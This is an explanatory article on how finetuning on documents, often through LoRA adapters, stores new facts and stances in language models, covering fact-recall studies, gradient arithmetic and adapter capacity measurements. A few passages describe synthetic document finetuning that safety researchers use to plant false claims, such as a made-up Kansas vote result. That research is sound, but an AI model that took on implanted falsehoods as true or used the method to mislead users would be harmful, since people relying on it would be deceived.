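# How finetuning on documents teaches a language model facts and stances, and where LoRA adapters store them

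## Documents, weights and LoRA adapters

Finetuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a chosen set of texts, much smaller than the set it was first trained on. If the texts are ordinary documents, such as news articles and encyclopedia entries, the finetuned model can often state facts that it could not state before. It can also acquire a stance, meaning a tendency to evaluate or advise in one direction across many questions. Engineers often finetune with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of new numbers that they add to a model and train while the model's own numbers stay fixed. People often finetune a model to bring it up to date. Safety researchers also use finetuning to plant false claims, so that they can study how a model behaves when it treats those claims as true.

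### An invented event

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a dataset for studying how models learn facts. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to invent 100 events and write fifteen documents about each, styled as news reports, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, company manuals and blogs. They then finetuned several open models on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text so that about 5% of the training samples were fiction. They did not train the models on any questions. One of the events involves ice cream carts driven by artificial intelligence. Before the training, Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, ranked the right name, Lila Sorvino, last of four options on a multiple-choice question about who was responsible for the carts. After the training, it ranked her first.

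One changed answer proves little, and the overall results are weaker than that example suggests. On questions about events in the training documents, the model's accuracy rose 13.4 points, from 31.9% to 45.3%, where blind guessing would give 25%. But the team had kept a third of the events out of training entirely, and accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much, by 12.9 points, from 30.5% to 43.4%. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from learning about particular events. One question about a held-out event suggests how this can happen. It asks who discovered a phenomenon called the Waterfall Whisper, and only one of the four options is a person's name. A model that has learned the general patterns of these documents is more likely to pick it. Some questions also offer two nearly identical answers, which limits the score that even a well-informed model could reach.

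Still, something in the model changed, because a control model trained only on the web text did not improve. Finding out what changed requires a rough understanding of the model's parts.

### Weights, activations and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. Training measures the model's error with the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If "Sorvino" follows "Lila" in the text and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the loss at that token is about 4.6. At a probability of 50%, the loss would be about 0.7. A program called an optimiser works out how each number in the model affects the loss, shifts the numbers slightly to lower it, and goes on to the next batch of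 text.

Those numbers are the weights. They stay the same for every input, and only training changes them. Activations are the lists of numbers, or vectors, that the model computes while processing a particular text and then discards. If a model answers a question about ice cream carts without an article in its input, the information in the activations that produce the answer must have come from the weights.

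Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of some tens of blocks with the same design. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every block reads from that vector and adds to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the update in one block is

h(new) = h(old) + a + m

where h is the residual stream at one position, a is the output of the block's attention layer and m is the output of its MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions. At the end of the phrase "the entrepreneur behind the ice cream carts is", for instance, it can fetch what earlier blocks computed at the position of "carts". The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately and has no access to the neighbours. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, which makes it several times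 longer, sets many of the resulting entries to zero or near it, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the vector back to its original length. Llama-3.1-8B uses a variant with two widening matrices and one narrowing matrix.

Each block only adds to the stream, so block 25 can still use what block 5 contributed unless a block in between has cancelled it. Changing the weights in one block can therefore affect the answer through any later block, which is one reason it is hard to locate a learned fact.

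### Documents and question-answer pairs

Document finetuning trains a model to predict every token of plain texts, as in pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training. The texts contain no questions or chat format. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a common version, which researchers call synthetic document finetuning. A model writes documents that all treat a chosen claim, called an implanted fact, as true. To plant one false claim in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Sutradhar and Roger generate 10,000 such documents and train on them for a single pass. One of the document sets in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) says that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they in fact rejected, and the training treats the texts "as if they were additional pre-training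 data". *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method often, but not always, gives a model something that behaves like a genuine belief.

In question-and-answer finetuning, the loss covers only the answer tokens, so the question serves as context that the model isn't trained to predict. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained this way in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. Each example consisted of an instruction to answer the following question, a question about some entity, and its short answer. They included the same questions in their later test to check that the model had learned what it was trained on.

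When a model is trained on question-answer pairs, the cue at test time is close to the cue in training. When it is trained on documents, it has to recall something from the middle of a narrative to answer a question it has never practised. An article may name Lila Sorvino before it mentions her carts, so the model practises recalling the carts from the name, but it must recall the name from the carts to answer the question.

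The wording of the texts also affects what a model learns. Before writing the full documents, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o outline each event as lists of people, places, dates and reasons. Models trained on these outlines soon reached a loss near zero, meaning they had almost memorised them, yet they improved the least on the questions. Training on the varied news, blog and encyclopedia versions helped more. The team distinguishes verbatim memorisation, the exact reproduction of a training text, from factual memorisation, the ability to answer questions about its content in other words. The outlines produced verbatim memorisation but little factual memorisation. Raising the share of fiction in the training mix to 50% or 100% seemed to have a similar effect, with models memorising the texts without any visible period in which they also got better at related ones. Because the study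 used only 100 events, the outlines gave the models few distinct texts to learn from, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the list format from that of repetition.

### The LoRA adapter

Full finetuning changes all of a model's weights, so each finetuned copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the weights and training a small correction to some of the matrices. They suspected that the change a model needs to adapt to a new task involves only a few independent directions.

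In the notation of Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, LoRA replaces a weight matrix W by

W + (a/r)BA

Here W is a frozen matrix that turns an input vector of length d_in into an output vector of length d_out. Training changes only A, which has r rows and d_in columns, and B, which has d_out rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and the fixed constant a sets the scale of the correction. The product BA has the same shape as W, but A and B together contain only r(d_in + d_out) numbers.

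Take one of the widening matrices in an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It receives vectors of length 4,096 and returns vectors of length 14,336.

| | Calculation | Numbers to train |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning of the matrix | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58,720,256 |
| LoRA at rank 16 | 16 × (14,336 + 4,096) | 294,912 |
| LoRA at rank 1 | 1 × (14,336 + 4,096) | 18,432 |

At rank 16, the adapter trains about 0.5% as many numbers as the matrix contains. But a matrix of this size can have up to 4,096 independent input-output directions, and the correction can use at most 16 of them.

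In the simplest case, rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying A by the input gives one number, which measures how far the input points along the direction A. The adapter multiplies B by that number and by the constant a, then adds the result to the layer's output. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix therefore amounts to a single rule, which adds B in proportion to how far the input points along A. An adapter of rank 16 holds sixteen such rules, which act together and may each do part of the same task. During training, the optimiser uses gradients to decide how to change A and B.

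Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training begins exactly at the unmodified base model. After training, an engineer can keep the adapter as a separate file or add (a/r)BA into W, in which case the model runs no slower than the original. For GPT-3, the adapter file takes up 35 megabytes when r is 4 and only two of the attention matrices in each layer are adapted. A higher r restricts the update less, and if r equals the full rank of each matrix and every matrix is adapted, LoRA roughly recovers the freedom of full finetuning.

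Two choices in the original LoRA work are poorly suited to studying facts. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and kept the MLP layers frozen, "both for simplicity and parameter-efficiency". They also judged the method mainly on tasks where the model transforms or classifies content supplied in the input, such as summarising a conversation or turning an English request into a database query. On such tasks a rank of one or two could be enough even for GPT-3, whose matrices allow a rank of 12,288. Those results don't imply that a rank of two would be enough to store several thousand unrelated facts.

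Later work often puts the adapter elsewhere. To store facts, Pletenev and colleagues trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the three MLP matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the same Meta model, but not on the attention matrices. The adapter has about 1.8 million trained parameters across the model's 32 layers, compared with eight billion frozen ones.

### How pretrained models recall facts

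By the time researchers began to ask where a model stores facts learned in finetuning, they had already studied the facts it learns in pretraining and generally believed that the MLP layers store them.

The idea goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP layer, written out, is a sum over many small units. Each unit has a key, which is one row of the first matrix, and a value, which is one row of the second. The layer compares the incoming vector with every key, and each value enters the output in proportion to how well its key matched:

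output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th key and value, and f is a simple function that turns negative matches into zero. A rank-1 adapter has the same form without the f: A plays the key, B the value.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 training passages that best matched each key. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the passages and found at least one for every key. Superficial patterns, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", dominated layers 1 to 9. Patterns in the upper layers more often concerned meaning. For example, one key in the top layer responded to passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a prediction of the next token and checked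 whether the most likely token matched the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. It did for up to 3.5% of the units in the upper layers, thousands of times the rate expected by chance, and almost never in the lower layers.

That is good evidence that MLP layers detect patterns and push towards likely next words, but only indirect evidence that they store facts. Detecting passages about television is not the same as storing who founded which company. In at least 68% of the examples, the layer's final prediction also differed from the top guess of every one of its units, so the units work in combination. The key-value view is still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same decomposition, and a good deal of research on editing facts in models starts from this view.

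*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, introduced causal tracing, a way to find which activations a model uses to recall an individual fact. Suppose the prompt is about the sport that LeBron James plays, and the answer is basketball. In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the name, which lowers the probability of "basketball". The third run repeats the noisy one, but the researchers restore a single saved activation, from one layer at one token position. If the probability recovers, that activation carried information needed for the answer. The general technique of replacing an internal vector in one run with a vector from another is called activation patching. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, restoring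 the output of MLP layers in the middle of the stack had the strongest effect, at the last token of the subject's name. Several later editing methods change a fact by rewriting only MLP weights.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) describes the whole sequence. In this account, the MLP layers hold the knowledge. The early ones add many of the subject's attributes to the representation of the last token of its name, a step the paper calls subject enrichment. Separately, information about the relation, here playing a sport, moves to the end of the prompt. Higher attention layers then extract the matching attribute from the subject's position and carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the next token.

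In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing with 1,000 prompts on a more recent model, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-7B. The middle MLP layers mattered, as before, but so did attention layers, whose effect peaked sharply in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject's name. Liu and colleagues conclude that early attention layers store factual associations alongside the MLP layers, and they report that an editing method that changes both kinds of weight outperforms methods that change only MLP weights.

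The editing result suggests that attention weights can hold facts when an edit puts them there. The tracing result supports the conclusion less firmly. A name like "LeBron James" spans several tokens, and some layer has to combine them before the model can look anything up. Early attention layers are a natural place for this, and restoring their output would bring back the right answer even if they stored nothing about basketball. Causal tracing identifies activations that carry needed information, but showing which weights store the fact takes an additional argument.

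All of these findings concern facts from pretraining, when every weight could change and a well-known fact appeared many times in many forms, so they don't show where a finetuned fact is stored. Finetuning starts from a model that already has mechanisms for looking up facts, and the new training may use those mechanisms or bypass them. With LoRA, the experimenter's choice of which matrices to adapt also limits where new facts can be stored. An adapter on the attention matrices alone stores whatever it learns in attention, even if all the model's earlier knowledge is in the MLP layers. The adapter of Pletenev and colleagues could change only the MLP layers.

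For any model trained on documents, there are three things to find out: what the training stored, which layers and kind of weight matrix hold it, and whether the model uses it. The training may have stored the fact itself, the wording of the texts, or only their stylistic habits. The held-back events in the ice cream experiment make this last case a real possibility. A model may show recall, which means answering a direct question about a trained fact, and still ignore the fact when a different question depends on it.

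## Theory and small models: how training writes an association

Any link that training forms between the ice cream carts and Lila Sorvino comes from lowering the next-token loss, since there is no separate step for storing facts. For a single weight matrix, the calculation is short enough to follow in full, and even this simple case explains a good deal about when a model recalls a trained fact.

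### What one training step writes

Take one linear layer, meaning one weight matrix W of the kind that adapters modify. At each token position t it receives a vector xₜ and returns yₜ = Wxₜ. Once the model has processed a batch of text, the training program works out an error vector eₜ for each position. Each entry of eₜ measures how fast the loss would rise if the matching entry of yₜ rose. The gradient for the whole matrix is

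G = Σ eₜxₜᵀ

The sum runs over all token positions, and xₜᵀ is the input written as a row, so each term is a matrix of the same shape as W. Plain gradient descent changes W by −ηG, where η is a small step size.

Every term in the sum has rank one and the same form as a unit in the key-value picture of MLP layers, with the input xₜ as the key and −ηeₜ as the value. For any later input x, the step adds

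−η Σ (xₜ · x) eₜ

to the layer's output. A training token therefore affects a later input only to the extent that the two input vectors are similar. Suppose an article names Lila Sorvino as the owner of the carts. At the position just before her name, the step attaches a push towards "Lila" to the vector that the layer received there. If that vector mostly represents the carts, a later question about the carts will bring the push back. If it mostly represents the wording of the preceding paragraph, the question won't.

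In real training, all the trainable layers change together, so each layer's inputs and errors drift from one step to the next. Most studies also use Adam or a variant of it, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient by the size of its recent values, so the weight update is no longer a simple sum of rank-one terms.

### An illustration of interference

The numbers here are made up to show the arithmetic. Suppose training has left a single association in the layer,

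ΔW = dkᵀ

where k is an input vector of length one and d is the change in output that training attached to it. When the layer receives k, its output shifts by d. A different input of length one, with a cosine of 0.3 to k, shifts the output by 0.3d, and an input at right angles to k causes no shift at all.

A partial shift of 0.3d may be harmless on its own. But suppose the layer also stores ten more associations, each with a key at cosine 0.3 to k and an output change as long as d but at right angles to it and to the others. When the layer receives k, it still adds d, but it also adds 0.3 of each of the other ten output changes. The combined length of this interference is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, times the length of d. The capacity measurements in the next section address how many facts a real adapter holds before interference gets this large.

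If k is instead a direction that nearly all inputs share, the update barely depends on the input. For example, if almost every vector that reaches the layer has a cosine of about 0.9 to k, the update shifts the output by about 0.9d for almost every input. It then works much like a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added whatever the input. Opinion training, covered later, may often end up close to this case.

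Whether training produces a specific association or a constant shift depends on the errors. Write each input as the average input x̄ plus a remainder zₜ. The gradient then splits into two parts:

G = (Σ eₜ)x̄ᵀ + Σ eₜzₜᵀ

The x̄ term is the constant shift. It grows large when the errors point the same way across tokens, as they would if every document called for the same change of tone. Thousands of unrelated facts produce errors in many directions, which largely cancel in the sum Σ eₜ, leaving mostly the part that depends on the particular input. Similarly, in the analysis of the first LoRA step in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026), the average input drops out if the errors for different classes average to zero. On this arithmetic alone, a uniform change of style or stance should need very few directions in the weights, and a long list of unrelated facts should need many.

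### Why B moves before A

Write the LoRA correction as sBA, with s for the fixed scale a/r. The chain rule gives

gradient for B = s G Aᵀ

gradient for A = s Bᵀ G

where G is the gradient that full finetuning would have used. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is exactly zero at the first step and only B moves. Writing A₀ for the random starting value of A, the first step gives

B₁ = −ηs G A₀ᵀ = −ηs Σ eₜ(A₀xₜ)ᵀ

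Each error vector is still paired with an input, but the adapter now receives the input only as A₀xₜ, a list of r random measurements. For two inputs at right angles, the cosine between their lists typically differs from zero by about 1/√r, which is 0.25 at rank 16. At rank 1, the list is a single number, and the first step can distinguish inputs only by its size and sign. A new adapter therefore starts with more interference than full finetuning, and a lower rank increases it.

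A begins to change at the second step, once B is no longer zero. The update to each row of A depends mostly on the inputs whose errors align with the corresponding column of B. The adapter therefore first learns output directions while its keys, the rows of A, are still random, and then the keys adapt to the inputs. With plain gradient descent, the first change to A is very small because it is proportional to η². Adam rescales the gradient, so A moves at nearly full speed from the second step.

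Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, prove a fuller version of this for a linear model. Throughout training, the output directions in B stay within those of the first full-finetuning gradient, while A gradually lines up with that gradient's input directions. They use this result to choose a better starting point, computing the full gradient once and initializing both A and B from its leading directions. In their tests, this beats ordinary LoRA on several benchmarks. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* gives a related reason why the starting directions matter. If A stays fixed, the first step lowers the loss by about the learning rate η times the squared size of the gradient for B, so the step reduces the loss only slightly when a random A misses the relevant inputs.

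It is less clear how long such early-training formulas hold. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (2025), image classifiers with an adapter on their last layer showed strong early alignment, but the approximation behind the theory becomes less accurate once the adapter's weights move away from zero.

This theory fits finetuning that needs a low-rank change much better than finetuning on a list of unrelated facts. Zhang, Liu and Chen assume that the change the model needs has low rank. Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, predict test error exactly for a rank-one update to a pretrained attention layer, but their adapter only has to find one hidden direction in synthetic data. In a single linear layer, mapping a thousand independent keys to a thousand independent outputs requires a correction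 of rank one thousand. A language model can use a lower rank because it only has to give the right token the highest score and has many layers to do it with, but none of these proofs establishes how much lower.

### The invented biographies

The gradient formula doesn't determine which key a fact is stored under. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran a foundational controlled experiment on this question. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, always in that order. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small transformers on these biographies from scratch, most of them with 124 million weights. The trained models predicted the first token of each attribute in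 the biographies with over 99% accuracy.

Allen-Zhu and Li then finetuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. With full finetuning, the models answered almost perfectly about people in the finetuning set, but their average accuracy on the held-out people was 9.7%. More than half of that came from birth dates, which always come right after the name and which the models got right 33% of the time. Even a model with 682 million weights, trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, failed in the same way.

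The team tried LoRA as well as full finetuning in the question stage, with ranks from 2 to 32 on two of the matrices in each attention layer and a separate low-rank update to the word embeddings. Accuracy rose only slightly. Because LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, the failure probably wasn't caused by finetuning overwriting the biographies. The adapter played no part in storing the facts, so we can't infer from this experiment how well LoRA learns new ones.

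Changing the way the facts first entered the model helped far more:

| How the model learned the biographies | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in shuffled order | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, with questions about half the people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

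To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to test what those vectors encode. In a model that had seen one biography per person, a probe predicted the employer only 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had learned something closer to "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta" than "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta". In terms of the gradient formula, training had attached the employer to a vector that summarized the whole preceding text, and a question containing only the name doesn't produce that vector. In a model trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

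Not every fact needs its own paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of 100,000 more people to the training data, five varied ones per person, and finetuned on questions about only those people. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. A model can apparently learn from varied biographies of some people to attach facts to names in general, including the names of people whose biographies it has seen in only one form.

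Attention seems to determine when this becomes possible. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer model with 44 million weights on similar biographies. The model first learned which attribute values were common, then plateaued before learning about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model's attention shifted towards the name. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the new model had no plateau.

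Their explanation is that an error at the word "Meta" can reach the layers working on "Anya Briar Forger" only through attention. Until attention connects the two positions, the error spreads over irrelevant tokens. An already pretrained model should have many such connections, which is one reason not to transfer the from-scratch figures directly to finetuning. (Zucchet and colleagues also found that finetuning on new people quickly damages what a model knew about old ones, which belongs with the later discussion of repeated updates.)

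### The same test on pretrained models

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on models with ordinary pretraining, including Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion weights. They describe no adapter, so they presumably used full finetuning. In March 2026 they published a shorter version in the proceedings of a Japanese conference, which carry a notice that it was not peer reviewed.

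The team invented 10,000 people with one biography each. Some models trained on the biographies and then on questions about half of the people. Others trained on a shuffled mixture of the two. Both kinds of Llama model reproduced at least 97% of the biography facts. Their answers about the other half of the people differed widely:

| Attribute, in biography order | Biographies, then questions | Mixed |
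|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

When the two stages are kept separate, accuracy falls steadily as more text comes between the name and the attribute. Blood type is the exception, but there are only eight types, so a random guess is right one time in eight. Average accuracy is 35.9%, still much better than the 9.7% of the from-scratch models. The effect of the varied biographies would predict some improvement, although the two studies also differ in the number of people. The mixed models received 10,571 training updates, against 7,220 for the two stages together, which weakens the comparison between mixed and two-stage training.

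Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the attribute from the vectors in layer 26 of Llama's 28 layers. In the two-stage model, the probe usually found the right attribute when the model was given the person's biography but missed it when the model was given a question about the same person. When they cut the biography down to the name and the one relevant phrase, as in "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", the difference between biography and question shrank to under ten points. Most of the trouble therefore came from the long text that preceded the attribute during training, and little came from the question format.

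They also compared gradients. In mixed training, for facts that the model later recalled, the gradients from a person's biography and from a question about the same attribute had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 throughout, so a step that helped with one helped with the other. In the question stage of two-stage training, the cosine similarity stayed below 0.7. This is good evidence that the two formats lead to different internal vectors when the model learns them separately. The evidence that this mismatch causes the failures is weaker. A probe shows what can be read out of a vector, which may differ from what the model uses, and the team chose the subspace for its vector comparisons partly to make failures stand out from successes.

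Document finetuning data contains no questions, so the main remedy available is to vary wording and order. Synthetic document finetuning provides plenty of this variety. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got poor results from repetitive outlines, which fits the same pattern.

### What question finetuning has to cover

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, study how many questions it takes to make well-stored facts available in a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. In pretraining, the model learns from sentences that contain a subject, a relation phrase such as "was born in", and an answer. The relation phrase is one of |R| equivalent wordings. Frequent facts appear with K different phrases each, and rare facts with one. A question consists of the subject and a special token that marks the question format, without a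 relation phrase.

Xu and Chen finetune on questions about n of the frequent facts and test the model on all the others. If n is larger than some constant times |R|, the error rate on the untested facts is at most

|R| · exp(−nK² / 2|R|²)

This bound doesn't include the number of stored facts. With ten relation phrases and 200 finetuning questions, the bound is below one in a billion if each fact appeared with five phrases in pretraining. If each appeared with only one, the bound is about 3.7, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Xu and Chen also prove that when nK/|R| is too small, the error stays above a fixed level, even though the facts may be in the weights.

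The first finetuning gradient may explain why the phrases matter. Pretraining taught the model that a relation phrase follows a subject, so when first given a question it tends to predict a phrase instead of the answer. The gradient lowers the outputs for relation phrases whenever the question token is present. Each example mainly affects the phrases that appeared with its own subject. Once the examples together cover every phrase, a condition Xu and Chen call relation covering, the answer can become the top prediction even for subjects that the finetuning never mentioned.

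It also explains why low-rank finetuning can work here. The question token appears in every finetuning example, so it provides a shared input direction like the one in the toy example, and a single rank-one term can account for most of the update. The low-rank guarantee requires more questions, with the number exceeding a constant times m|R|², where m is the number of MLP units per output token. Xu and Chen's low-rank method also differs slightly from LoRA. At every step, it computes the full gradient and keeps the best rank-one approximation, whereas LoRA trains A and B through their own gradients.

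Sharing a direction also has a drawback. If finetuning goes on too long, the question token alone starts to push the model towards the answers in the finetuning set, whatever the subject.

Their experiments on larger models weakly support the theory. Llama-3.2-1B, finetuned on questions about capitals, answered 26.4% of the test questions correctly after training on well-known places and 20.9% after training on obscure ones. Well-known places differ from obscure ones in many ways besides the number of phrasings in the pretraining text, so the gap may have other causes.

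Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, separate storing facts from accessing them more sharply. They build an MLP layer that already holds every fact, freeze it and train only the attention. The model must infer a relation from two examples and apply it to a third subject, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". In their proof, the relevant training reduces to thirteen attention numbers, and the number of training sequences needed grows far more slowly than the number of stored facts. In their experiments, eight sequences were often enough. However, the training includes the correct relation as an intermediate step, and without that step the same model can't get above one third accuracy.

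Both proofs assume that the vectors for different tokens are exactly orthogonal, which removes the interference that a cosine of 0.3 would cause. Xu and Chen also fix the second MLP matrix and leave out information about word order. A model with one layer of each kind can't show at what depth a fact is stored, or reproduce a recall process that large models spread over many layers. Both proofs also assume that the facts are already in the weights before finetuning begins, whereas document finetuning has to add new ones. Updates for unrelated facts have no common input like the question token, so the argument for why a rank-one update is enough doesn't apply to them.

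## Capacity measurements: how much an adapter holds, and in which layers

Researchers have to measure how many new, unrelated facts an adapter of a given size can hold, because theory doesn't predict the number. The most precise measurement uses meaningless text.

### Counting memorised bits

Tan and colleagues train adapters to memorise random sequences, following a method that Morris and colleagues devised for whole models. Each sequence is 64 tokens picked at random from a fixed list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, a model with no information about a sequence needs 11 bits to specify each token, or 704 bits in total.

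A model that has memorised something about the sequence x needs fewer bits. Its codelength is

ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. This is the next-token loss added up over the 64 tokens, with logarithms to base 2. The number of memorised bits is the saving compared with a blind guess:

m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

If the model reproduces a sequence with certainty, the codelength is zero and the model has memorised all 704 bits. If it gives every correct token a probability of 1/32, the codelength is 5 bits per token, or 320 in total, and the model has memorised 384 bits.

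This calculation would be ambiguous for ordinary text, because a model can predict a training article better either by storing it or by becoming better at English. Random sequences have nothing in common, so any saving on one must come from information about that sequence. As a check, Tan and colleagues also scored 1,024 random sequences left out of training, and the models saved less than a quarter of a bit on each.

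Researchers measure an adapter's capacity by adding up the memorised bits over the training set and repeating the experiment with larger sets until the total stops rising. One rank-16 adapter, with 197,000 trained parameters, stored 620,000 bits when the training set contained 1.4 million. It again stored 620,000 when the set contained 2.9 million bits, and 653,000 when it contained 5.8 million. Dividing the largest total by the number of trained parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

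Most of the measurements use a model with 2.2 million weights, which the team first trained on Wikipedia text. The model was small enough that they could run 256,000 training steps.

| What the training changes | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights (full finetuning) | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
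| Adapter on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Adapter on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The rank-16 adapter comes fairly close to full finetuning in bits stored per parameter. But it has far fewer parameters, so it stores about 670,000 bits in total, compared with nearly nine million for full finetuning.

Measured capacity was 14 to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than at the end of training. Even at the end, the rank-1 and attention-only adapters were still gaining 6 to 7% with each doubling of training time, so more training might close some of the gap between low and high ranks.

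A normal pretrained model has learned to predict language, which makes it worse than a blind guess at predicting random tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with about half a billion weights, needs 1,068 bits on average for a random sequence, while a blind guess needs 704. An adapter has to remove this excess of 364 bits before the formula counts anything as memorised. A rank-1 adapter on all of the model's attention and MLP matrices still reached 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. With the training set doubled to 6,400 sequences, the reading after 16,000 steps fell to zero. The adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens, but it hadn't brought any training sequence below 704 bits. An overloaded adapter may therefore learn a little about every sequence and still score zero on this measure.

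### Does the frozen model matter?

An adapter works through a frozen network, so its capacity might depend on what that network learned in pretraining. To test this, Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 adapter to a copy of the tiny model with random weights. It stored 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the copy trained on Wikipedia.

The cause was the scale of the last layer. A language model turns its final scores into probabilities, and in the random model the largest possible score for a token was about 3.8 while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. No adapter could raise the probability of the right token above e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047), or about 2%. The team then also trained a single number that multiplies all the scores. With this change, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model, more than the 2.96 it stored on the Wikipedia model. These comparisons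 rest on single runs, but the effect is large.

An adapter can therefore memorise arbitrary information without the features that pretraining creates. This doesn't carry over to useful facts, because using a fact takes more than reciting text verbatim. To answer a question worded differently from the training text, the model must produce internal vectors for the question like those it produces for the text, and there is no reason to expect an untrained network to do that.

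### How many telephone numbers?

The rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 550,000 parameters. It holds 2.22 bits per parameter after the shorter training run and 2.53 after the longer one, for totals of 1.22 million and 1.39 million bits. A random ten-digit number carries log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33.2 bits, so the adapter can hold at most about 37,000 such numbers after the shorter run and about 42,000 after the longer one. These limits assume that every stored bit encodes digits and that the adapter can distinguish all the names that might come up in a question.

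Experiments with actual names and numbers give far lower figures. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets. Their PhoneBook set pairs invented people with invented phone numbers. Each training example asks for someone's number and gives it, and a test answer counts only if every character is right. CounterFact contains statements that contradict what the model learned in pretraining, such as that Paris is in Italy. The team varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of data from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

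At any fixed rank, accuracy held up to a certain amount of data and then dropped sharply. Adapters with higher ranks could take more data before the drop. Back and colleagues also found that small adapters, with a rank of around 4, could handle the most data per parameter.

This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, who found that capacity per parameter rises with rank. But in the efficiency comparison, the largest data set was only 20 times the size of the smallest, while an adapter of rank 1,024 has 512 times as many parameters as one of rank 2. High ranks were therefore bound to look inefficient, however much they could have stored.

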